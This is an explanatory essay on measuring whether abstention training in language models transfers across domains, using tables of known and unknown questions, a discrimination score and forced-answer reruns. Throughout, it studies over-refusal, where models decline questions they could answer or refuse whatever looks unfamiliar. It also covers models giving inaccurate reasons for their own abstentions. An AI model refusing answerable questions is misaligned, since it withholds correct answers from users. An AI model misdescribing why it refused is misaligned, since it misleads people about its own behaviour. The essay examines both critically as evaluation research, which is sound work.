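# How to tell whether trained abstention transfers to new domains or the model only refuses more

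## What abstention training teaches and what transfer would mean

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer a question. By default, a large language model answers almost anything, and when it doesn't know the answer, it tends to produce a fluent but invented one, called a hallucination. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three reasons to abstain: the question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or the request may conflict with human values, as a request for dangerous instructions does. Abstention training usually targets missing knowledge. The developer fine-tunes a model (continues its training on a smaller, chosen dataset) to answer the questions it would get right and to say some version of "I don't know" to those it would get wrong.

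No developer can cover every subject that users will ask about, so the value of abstention training depends on transfer, meaning whether a model that learns to refuse questions on some subjects also refuses the right questions on others. The obvious test is to run the tuned model on a dataset from outside its training material. But a model that has only become more reluctant to answer can also refuse more on that dataset and be correct more often when it does answer, so these two results alone don't show that the skill has transferred.

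### The recipe

The standard method is refusal-aware instruction tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) named and gave its usual form in *R-Tuning*. They start from a dataset of questions with known answers and have the untuned model answer each question once. Questions where the model's answer matches the label go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. They then rewrite the training text to mark which set each question is in, and fine-tune the model on it with the ordinary next-word objective, counting errors only on the answer and the expression of certainty.

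The rewriting has two variants. The main one keeps the true answer to every question, then adds the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A model tuned on this text always answers, then states whether it is sure. The replacement variant swaps the answer to every uncertain question for one of sixteen stock phrases, such as "It is not known", so a model tuned on it either answers or refuses. When Zhang and colleagues asked this second model what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, it replied that it did not know. A model tuned conventionally on the same questions answered music, although DuBridge was a physicist.

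Zhang and colleagues preferred the appended verdict because replacement throws away good labels and leaves no confidence score to rank answers by. Later work still often treats R-Tuning as the replacement variant, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does. An evaluator should check which variant a result concerns, because with the appended verdict somebody has to decide that "I am unsure" counts as a refusal.

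The argument over transfer began with a claim in the same 2023 work. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of five datasets and tested it on a sixth, the question-answering part of HaluEval. There it beat the conventionally tuned model on average precision, a score that is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on any one task and improves when training includes more tasks.

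That is a large conclusion to draw from one unseen dataset, and the dataset was not very different from the training data. Its sample question is which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and the sample from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, is which of two magazines started first. Both come with a passage. In addition, average precision measures how well the model's confidence ranks its answers and does not count refusals, so it cannot show which questions a deployed model would decline.

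Other studies have found less transfer. Wen and colleagues note that researchers disagree, and cite work by Feng and colleagues in which abstention-aware tuning struggled to generalise across domains and models. The disagreement continues. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods and found the ability hard to transfer to other material, while An and colleagues report strong generalisation from a training method that filters out ambiguous questions.

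### What the training signal rewards

Abstention training rewards the model for predicting, from the question, whether the target text will be an answer or an expression of doubt. The objective has no term for self-knowledge, so the model can use any feature that helps with this prediction. The hope is that it learns to use an internal signal of confidence, but it can also use the subject, the wording, the instructions in the prompt, and the frequency of refusals in the data.

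Some of these shortcuts are visible in the training sets. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of their questions, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is to the model. For OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest model they used, the average perplexity of questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam dataset) was 33 in the certain set and 462 in the uncertain set. They took this as a sign that the split tracks what the model knows, and they may well be right. But with a gap that wide, the model could also meet much of its training target by refusing questions with high perplexity, and in a new domain it might be able to answer such questions correctly. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the averages were 58 and 63, so this shortcut is less available there.

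*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a model can learn to abstain only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. Half the training prompts explicitly included the instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed it from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that the frequency of refusals also depended on the training data. Their model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, and always abstained when the share was 50%.

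The labels are also noisy. An and colleagues point out that sampling one answer per question lets lucky guesses into the certain set. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe two more problems in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. First, questions with nearly identical internal representations in the model can receive opposite labels. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, so labels become outdated during training. After a short round of tuning on material that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already handled well, its performance improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below one half. Both problems push towards over-refusal, the refusal of questions the model could have answered. As an example, Zhu and colleagues cite drops in accuracy after tuning by the basic recipe, from 45.05% to 28.57% on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93%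 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

A tuned model may refuse based on a sense of its own knowledge, on surface cues, or on a mixture of the two. We cannot tell which from the training set, because all of these explanations predict the same labels there.

### Four outcomes

To separate what the model can answer from what it does answer, evaluators run it twice on the same test set. In the first run they forbid refusals and mark every answer. A question is *known* if the model gets it right and *unknown* if it gets it wrong. In the second run they allow refusals. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is known or unknown and whether the model answered or refused.

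| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | Correct answer | Over-refusal: a correct answer lost |
| **Unknown question** | Error | Error avoided |

An and colleagues use a similar table but decide what the model knows from its answers before tuning. They therefore need an extra cell for questions that the model got right before tuning and gets wrong afterward. Using the tuned model's forced answers instead keeps the table at four cells, except for the occasional question where the model's answer changes between runs.

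Some replies do not fit one column. Wen and colleagues allow for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found such replies after training had raised the refusal rate close to its maximum. The evaluator has to set a rule for classifying them before counting.

Several quantities follow from the table. *Base accuracy*, written *a*, is the share of all questions that are known. The share of known questions that the model answers is *h*, and the share of unknown questions that it answers is *f*. *Coverage* is the share of all questions it answers, and the refusal rate is one minus that. *Accuracy when answering* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered. In symbols:

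- coverage = *a·h* + (1 − *a*)·*f*
- accuracy when answering = *a·h* / (*a·h* + (1 − *a*)·*f*)
- *J* = *h* − *f*

*J* measures *discrimination*, how well refusals separate unknown from known questions within one test set. It is 1 when the model answers every known question and refuses every unknown one, and 0 when it refuses both kinds at the same rate.

Suppose three models know the answers to the same 400 questions in a test set of 1,000, so *a* is 0.40. The models differ only in which questions they refuse.

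| | Selective | Blanket | Mostly blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, answered | 360 | 192 | 120 |
| Known, refused | 40 | 208 | 280 |
| Unknown, answered | 120 | 288 | 120 |
| Unknown, refused | 480 | 312 | 480 |
| *h* | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| *f* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| *J* | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 48% | 48% | 24% |
| Accuracy when answering | 75% | 40% | 50% |

The selective and blanket models both refuse 52% of questions, so refusal rate alone does not measure discrimination. Their accuracy when answering does differ. If a model refuses regardless of what it knows, the questions it answers are a random sample of the whole set and its accuracy stays at *a*. It follows from the formula above that accuracy exceeds *a* exactly when *h* exceeds *f*.

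The mostly blanket model refuses 76% of the questions, its accuracy when answering is ten points above base accuracy, and it avoids as many errors as the selective model. An evaluator with only those figures might well report a success, but the model also refused 280 of the 400 questions it could have answered.

Even a rise in accuracy on the answered questions is informative only when compared with the tuned model's own accuracy when forced to answer every question. If the baseline is the untuned model, the rise may only mean that fine-tuning taught the model some answers. And if the test set mixes easy and hard subjects, a model can raise its accuracy by refusing every question on the hard subjects, without distinguishing the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong within any subject.

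*J* describes refusals at only one *threshold*, the amount of doubt it takes for the model to refuse. Moving the threshold usually changes *J*, even when the model's doubt tracks its errors just as well as before. For example, a model that refuses everything has a *J* of 0, even if its doubt tracks its errors perfectly. A low *J* therefore shows that the refusals are poorly targeted at the current threshold, but not whether a different threshold would improve them.

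### Transfer, and questions nobody can answer

Genuine transfer means the tuned model can discriminate within the new domain, refusing unknown questions at a clearly higher rate than known ones. In blanket refusal, the model refuses more often, but *h* and *f* are about equal. Most real results will be between these two, so it makes more sense to ask how much discrimination carried over to the new domain than whether any did.

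The definition requires known questions in the test set, and many abstention tests have none. They use only *unanswerable* questions, which have no correct answer for anyone. Zhang and colleagues used several sets of this kind, including FalseQA, which has a question about why mice can catch cats, and NEC, which has one about the lifespan of the Leogoteo, a creature that does not exist. Their tuned models refused nearly all such questions, as they should. But on a set like this, *a* is zero, *h* is undefined, and a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

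*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on non-existent concepts, presents evidence that a model's behaviour on these concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. If so, unanswerable questions may help to estimate *f*, the rate at which a model answers questions whose answers it does not know. However, they do not measure *h*, and over-refusal shows up only in *h*.

The counts also need to exclude safety refusals. These have their own training data and can interfere with knowledge-based refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models given safety tuning before knowledge tuning lost a substantial amount of general capability and of correct factual answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

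### What the difference costs

Each cell has consequences for whoever deploys the model. In the example above, the selective model loses 40 correct answers and avoids 480 errors, or 12 errors avoided for each correct answer lost. The blanket model avoids 1.5 errors for each correct answer lost, which is the ratio of unknown to known questions in the test set. Suppressing answers at random would give the same ratio without training.

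A recent case comes close to the second bargain. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, supplying passages from an older copy of the game's wiki with each question. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concern features that the wiki documented only later. These 300 have answers, although the benchmark labels them unanswerable. They are better described as almost purely unknown, since the most successful model family got only about a fifth right without the passages, apparently by informed guessing. The abstention-tuned model Trust-Align 3B looked excellent on these questions, correctly abstaining on 89.3%, against 35.7% for the model it was tuned from.

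On the other 700 questions, whose answers were in the wiki copy, it attempted only 43.6%. The untuned model scored 43.2% on the 395 that Trust-Align refused and 49.1% on all 700, so the refused questions were only a little harder than average. If we treat those scores as the share of questions the model knew, *h* is about 0.50, *f* is about 0.37 and *J* is about 0.13. The refusals avoided roughly 1.3 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with about 1.0 for random refusal. The larger Trust-Align 7B also has a *J* near 0.13 by the same calculation. These figures are rough because the scores include half marks and come from the untuned model.

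Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models "along the trade-off rather than beyond it". They add that their setting differs from the one Trust-Align's developers trained for, because Trust-Align teaches a model to answer only from the supplied documents, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. That difference offers a deployer little reassurance, since users will rarely keep to the training conditions either.

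## Why refusals rise on harder questions

A new domain is often harder for a model than its training domain. Zhang and colleagues split ParaRel and MMLU by subject, trained on half of the subjects and held out the rest. Their conventionally tuned LLaMA-7B scored 64% on the ParaRel subjects it had trained on and 43% on the held-out ones. On MMLU, it scored higher on the held-out subjects (39%) than on the training subjects (33%). Differences in difficulty this large change the refusal rate even if the model decides when to refuse in the same way as before.

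With base accuracy *a*, the model refuses 1 − *h* of the known questions and 1 − *f* of the unknown ones, so:

- refusal rate = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

The right-hand side rearranges to (1 − *f*) − *a·J*. If *h* and *f* stay fixed, every ten-point drop in base accuracy raises the refusal rate by ten times *J* points. The increase is five points when *J* is 0.5 and zero when *J* is 0. We should therefore expect a model that abstains well to refuse more on harder questions, but other changes also raise the refusal rate.

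*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by the initial model's answers, as An and colleagues do, so its method would give a different value of *a*. If the model forgets an answer during tuning and then rightly refuses the question, this method counts the refusal as an over-refusal.

### Three routes from 25% to 45%

Suppose a model refuses 25% of questions in its training domain and 45% in a new one. At least three changes could cause that rise.

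| | *a* | *h* | *f* | *J* | Refusals | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 25% | 84% |
| New domain, more unknown questions | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 45% | 49% |
| New domain, moved threshold | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 45% | 89% |
| New domain, lost discrimination | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 45% | 70% |

When a test contains more unknown questions, the model refuses more often overall because it tends to refuse that kind, even though its refusal rate for each kind of question hasn't changed.

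To see how a threshold moves, imagine that the model's doubt has three levels. Of the known questions, 70% raise low doubt, 20% medium and 10% high. Of the unknown questions, 20% raise low doubt, 20% medium and 60% high. Refusing only at high doubt gives the first row of the table, and refusing at medium doubt as well gives the third. The model's doubt is as informative as before, but it now takes less of it to trigger a refusal, so *h* and *f* fall together. (I chose the numbers so that *J* comes out the same at both thresholds, which it usually won't. Scores that cover every threshold at once avoid this problem.)

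When the model can no longer tell known questions from unknown ones, *h* and *f* become equal. The refusal rate can then rise, fall or stay the same. If both had been 0.75, for example, it would have stayed at 25%. It rises only if the model mistakes enough known questions for unknown ones. A real change of domain can combine all three changes, and we can't work out from the refusal rate alone how much each contributed.

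Now compare two models that both go from 25% to 45%. Model A is the one in the first two rows of the table: it keeps *h* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.4 while *a* falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Model B knows the same answers but refuses at random, 25% of the time in the training domain and 45% of the time in the new one. Per 1,000 questions in the new domain:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered | 270 | 165 |
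| Known, refused | 30 | 135 |
| Unknown, answered | 280 | 385 |
| Unknown, refused | 420 | 315 |
| Refusals | 45% | 45% |
| Accuracy when answering | 49% | 30% |

We can tell these models apart by comparing each one's accuracy when answering with base accuracy in the same domain. A's accuracy drops from 84% in the training domain to 49% in the new one, but it is 14 points above base accuracy in the first and 19 points above in the second, while B's is never above base accuracy. A's refusals are therefore as well targeted as before, and an evaluator who expects a good abstainer to hold its accuracy steady would wrongly conclude that its skill had failed to transfer.

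### How far a prompt can move the threshold

Moving the refusal threshold takes no training. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, with prompts that ranged from forbidding refusals to telling the model to refuse rather than risk a wrong answer.

Thakur and colleagues measured how much a prompt can affect refusals on their Minecraft benchmark. They borrowed a prompt that tells the model to answer only from the supplied passage, and tried it on six open-weight models, some in more than one setting. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. Under the benchmark's usual prompt, which lets models use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the right passage, so a model that followed the borrowed prompt had to refuse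 many questions even if it knew the answers.

The effect of a prompt can also be mistaken for an effect of training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" and state what information is missing. The researchers then tested it on questions about Carnatic music from a dataset not used in training. It refused more of the unanswerable questions than the starting model did, while accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed. The researchers took this as a sign that abstention had transferred.

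Thakur and colleagues retested the model on Minecraft questions, using the prompt template it was trained with. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the untuned model under the usual prompt. But the untuned model reached 75.7% when given the same template, so the template alone accounts for 40 points of the 52-point difference.

The other 12 points look more like a real gain. With the template, the untuned model attempted 24.3% of the unanswerable questions and 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training roughly halved the first figure, to 12.3%. If it had done so by adding refusals at random, attempts at answerable questions would also have halved, to about 38%, but they fell only to 73.1%. So the training helped the model tell the two groups apart. This is still not *J*, because the answerable group includes many questions that the model gets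 wrong.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

Differences in difficulty cause another error when an evaluator adds up counts from several test sets. For example, an easy set and a hard set might each have 1,000 questions, with base accuracies of 0.8 and 0.3. The model refuses 10% of the easy set and 60% of the hard set, at random within each.

| | Easy set | Hard set | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, answered | 720 | 120 | 840 |
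| Known, refused | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Unknown, answered | 180 | 280 | 460 |
| Unknown, refused | 20 | 420 | 440 |
| *h* | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| *f* | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| *J* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Base accuracy | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Accuracy when answering | 80% | 30% | 65% |

Within each set, the model cannot distinguish known questions from unknown ones. Across the pooled sets, it has a *J* of about 0.25 and beats base accuracy by ten points, because the easy set, where the model answers freely, contains 73% of the known questions but only 22% of the unknown ones. The pooled *J* is the difference between these two shares (0.51) multiplied by the difference in coverage between the sets (0.5).

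The 0.25 has some value to a deployer whose users ask both kinds of question equally often, since they get 65% accuracy instead of the 55% they would get if the model refused at the same rate everywhere. But a written list of hard subjects would give the same improvement. Someone who asks only about the hard subject loses 180 of 300 correct answers, with no improvement in accuracy on the questions the model still answers. The result is also no reason to expect discrimination in a third subject.

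Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model is too cautious on the easy set (*h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1) and too bold on the hard one (*h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5). Its *J* is 0.4 on each set, but the pooled *J* is 0.20.

A single benchmark can contain the same mixture. MMLU spans 57 subjects, and a model that refuses by subject will show a positive *J* on the whole benchmark. Computing *J* within each subject before averaging avoids this problem, as does standardising by difficulty if the counts per subject are too small.

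### Refusing whatever looks unfamiliar

If a model refuses more in a new domain but can't tell which questions it would get wrong, it must be reacting to something else, probably unfamiliarity. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains how fine-tuning could cause this. When a training question is familiar, fine-tuning can build on associations the model already has that lead towards the answer. Those associations are mostly missing for an unfamiliar question, but the model can still reduce its training loss by learning what response usually goes with unfamiliar questions and giving it whatever the question is. The paper calls this response a "blind guess" and predicts that the model will fall back on it whenever a test question is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar training examples are all labelled "I don't know", the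 blind guess is a refusal.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. For TriviaQA, they scored unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers per question from the untuned model and counting the wrong ones. For MMLU, they used the probability the untuned model assigned to the correct option. One MMLU experiment, which did not involve refusal, compared two versions of the training data. In the first, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the unfamiliar examples had only B or C as their answer. Both tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

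On TriviaQA they compared three sets of labels:

- the true answer to every question
- the true answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones
- the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random

As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, and the model trained on targeted refusals refused more often. A third model, deliberately made a blanket refuser by placing the refusals in its training data at random, behaved the same however unfamiliar the questions were. It saw exactly as many refusals in training as the second model, so the amount of refusal in the training data cannot explain why the second model refused more on unfamiliar questions.

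They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version, but lost nothing in the other. A random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining only in the first version. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first reward guessed and models trained with the second abstained. When abstaining loses nothing, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

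These experiments did not test a new domain, because Kang and colleagues deliberately drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training questions. They also measured unfamiliarity by the untuned model's errors, so an unfamiliar question was nearly the same as one the model could not answer. In a new domain the two could differ. The model might know the answer to a question with unusual legal phrasing but not know an obscure fact about a famous person. A model that refuses based on unfamiliarity would wrongly refuse the legal question and give a wrong answer to the other. It would also refuse nearly every question in a domain where nearly all of them looked unfamiliar.

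*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for the familiarity signal inside Gemma 2 2B and found internal features that respond to whether the model recognises a person or thing. Artificially activating the feature for unknown entities made the chat model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Activating the feature for known entities made it refuse slightly less often, and it could invent an answer instead.

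*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on the newer Gemma-4-12B. The model refused questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly ones with low internal familiarity scores. In about 95% of pairs of one refused and one answered athlete, the refused one had the lower score. Seven refusals is a small sample, but shifting the familiarity signal for well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" also raised refusals steadily. A separate direction in a later layer could suppress refusals without changing familiarity, so the familiarity signal is not just the decision to refuse.

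I find this fairly convincing evidence that familiarity can cause refusals. The two studies don't show how much of the rise in refusals in a new domain familiarity explains, because they used general chat models rather than models tuned to abstain on one subject and then tested on another. Familiarity may also be a decent guide to knowledge when questions ask about named people, so a model that relies on it could have a fairly high *J* on those questions and a low one elsewhere.

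### Tests with nothing to answer

A model that refuses any question that looks strange will do very well on questions nobody can answer. Zhang and colleagues report these refusal rates for LLaMA-7B on three sets of such questions. In their prompts, they told the conventionally tuned and untuned models that they were allowed to refuse.

| | Questions | R-Tuning | Conventional tuning | Untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
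| FalseQA | 2,365 | 96.6% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| NEC | 2,078 | 99.2% | 20.6% | 2.0% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable part | 1,032 | 95.5% | 34.8% | 17.0% |

The training clearly had a large effect, but none of these questions can reveal over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, which could have revealed it. Even if we treat the unanswerable questions as unknown ones, the SelfAware result only fixes *f* at about 0.05. Since *h* could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, *J* could be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.95.

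A model may also be able to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording. One SelfAware example reads, "Often called high energy particles, what gives life to them?" A model could learn to refuse questions worded this oddly without drawing on its knowledge. To guard against this, Thakur and colleagues generated answerable and unanswerable questions by the same procedure, chose the generator whose two kinds were hardest to tell apart by wording, and discarded questions with words such as "new" or "recently" that hinted at a late addition to the game.

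The largest benchmark in this area does include answerable questions. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including false premises, missing context and events after the model's training. Their headline score is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They also report:

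- precision, the share of abstentions that fell on questions calling for one
- F1, which combines precision and recall
- accuracy on answerable questions

Because the researchers report precision as well as recall, we know that a system prompt encouraging abstention raised recall without significantly lowering precision. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so they conclude that models rarely abstain too much.

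That conclusion needs some care, because precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a set has 900 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model refuses half of each at random. Its precision is 90%, even though it refused half of the questions it should have attempted. The refusal rate on answerable questions would show this. Also, the language model that judged whether a response was an abstention could see the label for whether the model should abstain, which might have biased borderline judgments towards agreeing with the label.

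A question can be answerable even when the model doesn't know the answer. If the model declines to answer for that reason, abstention precision counts this as a mistake. Questions labeled unanswerable can also turn out to be answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a version of Natural Questions after finding that many of its questions could be answered without the supposedly necessary context.

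Some benchmarks pair questions a model should answer with questions it should decline. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this for models that carry out tasks, and measures both over- and under-abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues paired mathematics and science problems with copies that had the context removed. A model that refuses everything fails the answerable question in each pair. However, a model can pass by reading carefully, because the text shows that context is missing. The text gives no such clue when a question is complete but the model doesn't know the answer.

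## How to find out which refused questions the model could answer

A refused question has no answer to mark, so filling in the four-outcome table requires a second run, the forced-answer pass, in which the model must answer.

### The two passes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask every question in the test set with a prompt that permits refusal.
2. Grade each reply as correct, wrong or refused.
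3. Ask the refused questions again with a prompt that forbids refusal and is otherwise the same.
4. Grade the new answers. A correct one means the model refused a known question, and a wrong one means it refused an unknown question.

Suppose the first pass on 1,000 questions gives 300 correct answers, 250 wrong answers and 450 refusals, and the model gets 90 of those 450 right when forced to answer. It can then answer 390 questions correctly, so *h* is 300/390, or 0.77. It can't answer the other 610, so *f* is 250/610, or 0.41, and *J* is 0.36. A quick check that needs no table is to compare the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, 55%, with its accuracy on those it refused, 20%. If the two were equal, *J* would be zero.

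*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* uses these two passes to compute its Refusal Index, which measures how closely refusals correspond to errors. In the first pass, the prompt includes ten worked examples, and the model must put either an answer or the word "UNANSWERED" between two tags. The researchers make the model more cautious by raising the number of examples that end in "UNANSWERED" from none to six and strengthening the instruction. The second prompt keeps the format but requires an answer every time.

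Forcing the model to answer only the questions it refused saves money, but the answered and refused questions are then graded under different prompts. If the forcing prompt lowers accuracy, the refused questions look harder than they are. For example, a model might refuse half of 1,000 questions at random and have an accuracy of 40% under the original prompt but 36% under the forcing prompt. Its *J* should be zero, but it comes out at 0.04.

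The researchers looked for such side effects by comparing grades on questions that a model had answered under two prompts. The grades agreed more than 90% of the time, but high agreement is weaker evidence when accuracy is low. Gemma-3-12B was right on only 6% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, and two unrelated sets of grades with that accuracy would agree on 89% of questions. A more sensitive check is to also force answers to a sample of the questions the model had already answered, and see whether the number of correct answers changes.

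### Answers that are right only some of the time

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore sample ten answers to each open-ended question and count the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. A single sample takes less compute but gives a different *J*, as this invented test set shows.

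| Chance of a correct answer | Questions | Answered when refusal is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 270 |
| 50% | 200 | 120 |
| 10% | 500 | 100 |

With one sample per question, *J* averages 0.44. If "known" means that the model is right more than half the time, *J* is 0.59. The 0.44 describes single replies, which are what users see, and the 0.59 describes whether the model refuses questions it usually gets wrong. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator has to use the same one in both domains, because a change of rule could look like a change in discrimination.

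Refusals vary between runs too. The Refusal Index paper checked its method by asking each question 100 times and recording how often the model refused. Few evaluators will want to run that many repeats, but a handful would show whether the refusals are stable enough to analyse from a single run.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, because repeated sampling doesn't always expose them: a model with a habit of choosing option C will be "right" every time the answer is C. Suppose the model really knows a share *a* of the questions and guesses the rest correctly with probability *g*, and that its luck has nothing to do with which questions it refuses. The forced-answer pass then counts the lucky guesses as known questions, and:

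- measured *J* = true *J* × *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)·*g*)

With four options, *g* is 0.25. If a model's true *J* is 0.60, its measured *J* will be 0.54 in a domain where it can answer 70% of the questions without guessing, and 0.30 in one where it can answer 20%. An evaluator could easily mistake this drop for a loss of discrimination, although the model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't equally well in both domains. Open-ended questions mostly avoid the problem. For multiple choice, the evaluator can ask each question several times with the options in a different order, or estimate *a* from the forced accuracy and correct *J* with the formula.

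The correction matters for Ling, Liu and colleagues' *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025). They gave three models true/false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the option and reran the problems the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems and abstained because of the extra option.

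But a coin toss gets 50% right, so if a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, 66% means that it knew about a third of them. The "Unknown" option caused a lot of over-refusal, but the counts also show that the abstentions were selective. On one of the two datasets, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% right without the option. With it, the model got 53.0% right, chose "Unknown" for 42.4% and got 4.6% wrong. If its answers stayed the same between runs, it abstained on 32% of the problems it could get right and on 79% of those it got wrong. That is a *J* of about 0.46, or 0.64 after correcting for guesses.

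### When a forced answer misleads

Some models keep refusing when told not to. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* counts a refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer. This does little harm if such refusals are rare, as the researchers found for most of the general-purpose models they tested. A model with heavy abstention training may keep refusing more often, and the rule would then overstate how many of its refused questions it could not answer.

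The blanket model from the first worked example answered 192 of the 400 known questions and 288 of the 600 unknown ones. If the forced pass still leaves half of its 520 refusals in place, the rule moves 104 known questions into the unknown group. *J* then rises from 0 to 0.24, so the model appears to discriminate between known and unknown questions when it doesn't.

The evaluator should therefore count persistent refusals separately and compute *J* twice, once treating them all as unknown and once treating them all as known. In this example the results are 0.24 and −0.30, which are too far apart to support a conclusion, so the evaluator needs a better way to force answers. One option is to write the first words of the reply, such as "The answer is", and let the model continue. For multiple choice, the evaluator can skip the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option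 letters. Zhu and colleagues use these probabilities to judge what the model knows when they build their training data.

A correct forced answer can also overstate what the model had available when it refused. If the model refuses immediately in the first pass but writes several paragraphs of reasoning in the second, it may work out an answer it couldn't have recalled. The evaluator can reduce this difference by using the same reasoning instructions and maximum length in both passes.

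Asking the model why it refused can't replace the second pass. Ling and colleagues asked their models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could. The models said nobody could in 94.6–100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. Their written reasoning was not much clearer, since a classifier that read it found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the abstentions and assigned a wrong one in 37.4%.

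### Known to which model?

So far, a question has counted as "known" if the tuned model answers it correctly when forced to answer. Many studies instead test the starting model, before abstention training. A third option is to test a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on the same questions but with no refusals in the data. The set of known questions can differ between the three models, because fine-tuning causes a model to gain some correct answers and lose others.

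In the invented example below, models A and B have the same knowledge after tuning. A refuses based on what the starting model knew, while B refuses based on what it knows now.

| | Questions | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before and after tuning | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| Forgotten during tuning | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| Learned during tuning | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Never known | 480 | 96 | 96 |
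| *J*, judged by the starting model | | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| *J*, judged by the tuned model | | 0.43 | 0.68 |

A is right on 56% of the questions it answers, compared with 71% for B. It answers 128 questions that it now gets wrong and refuses 48 that it has learned to answer. Yet A looks much better than B when both are judged by which questions the starting model could answer.

Training can greatly change how many questions a model answers correctly. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, MiMo-7B answered 36.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training and 61.5% wrongly, so it knew at most 38.5% of the answers, even if it knew all of the remaining 2%. After training, one version answered 45.9% correctly while refusing about a quarter of the questions. The training had therefore taught the model new answers or made existing knowledge easier to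 recall, so the starting model would be a poor guide to what the tuned one knows. *Abstain-R1* also reports that accuracy on answerable questions rose during training, along with abstention.

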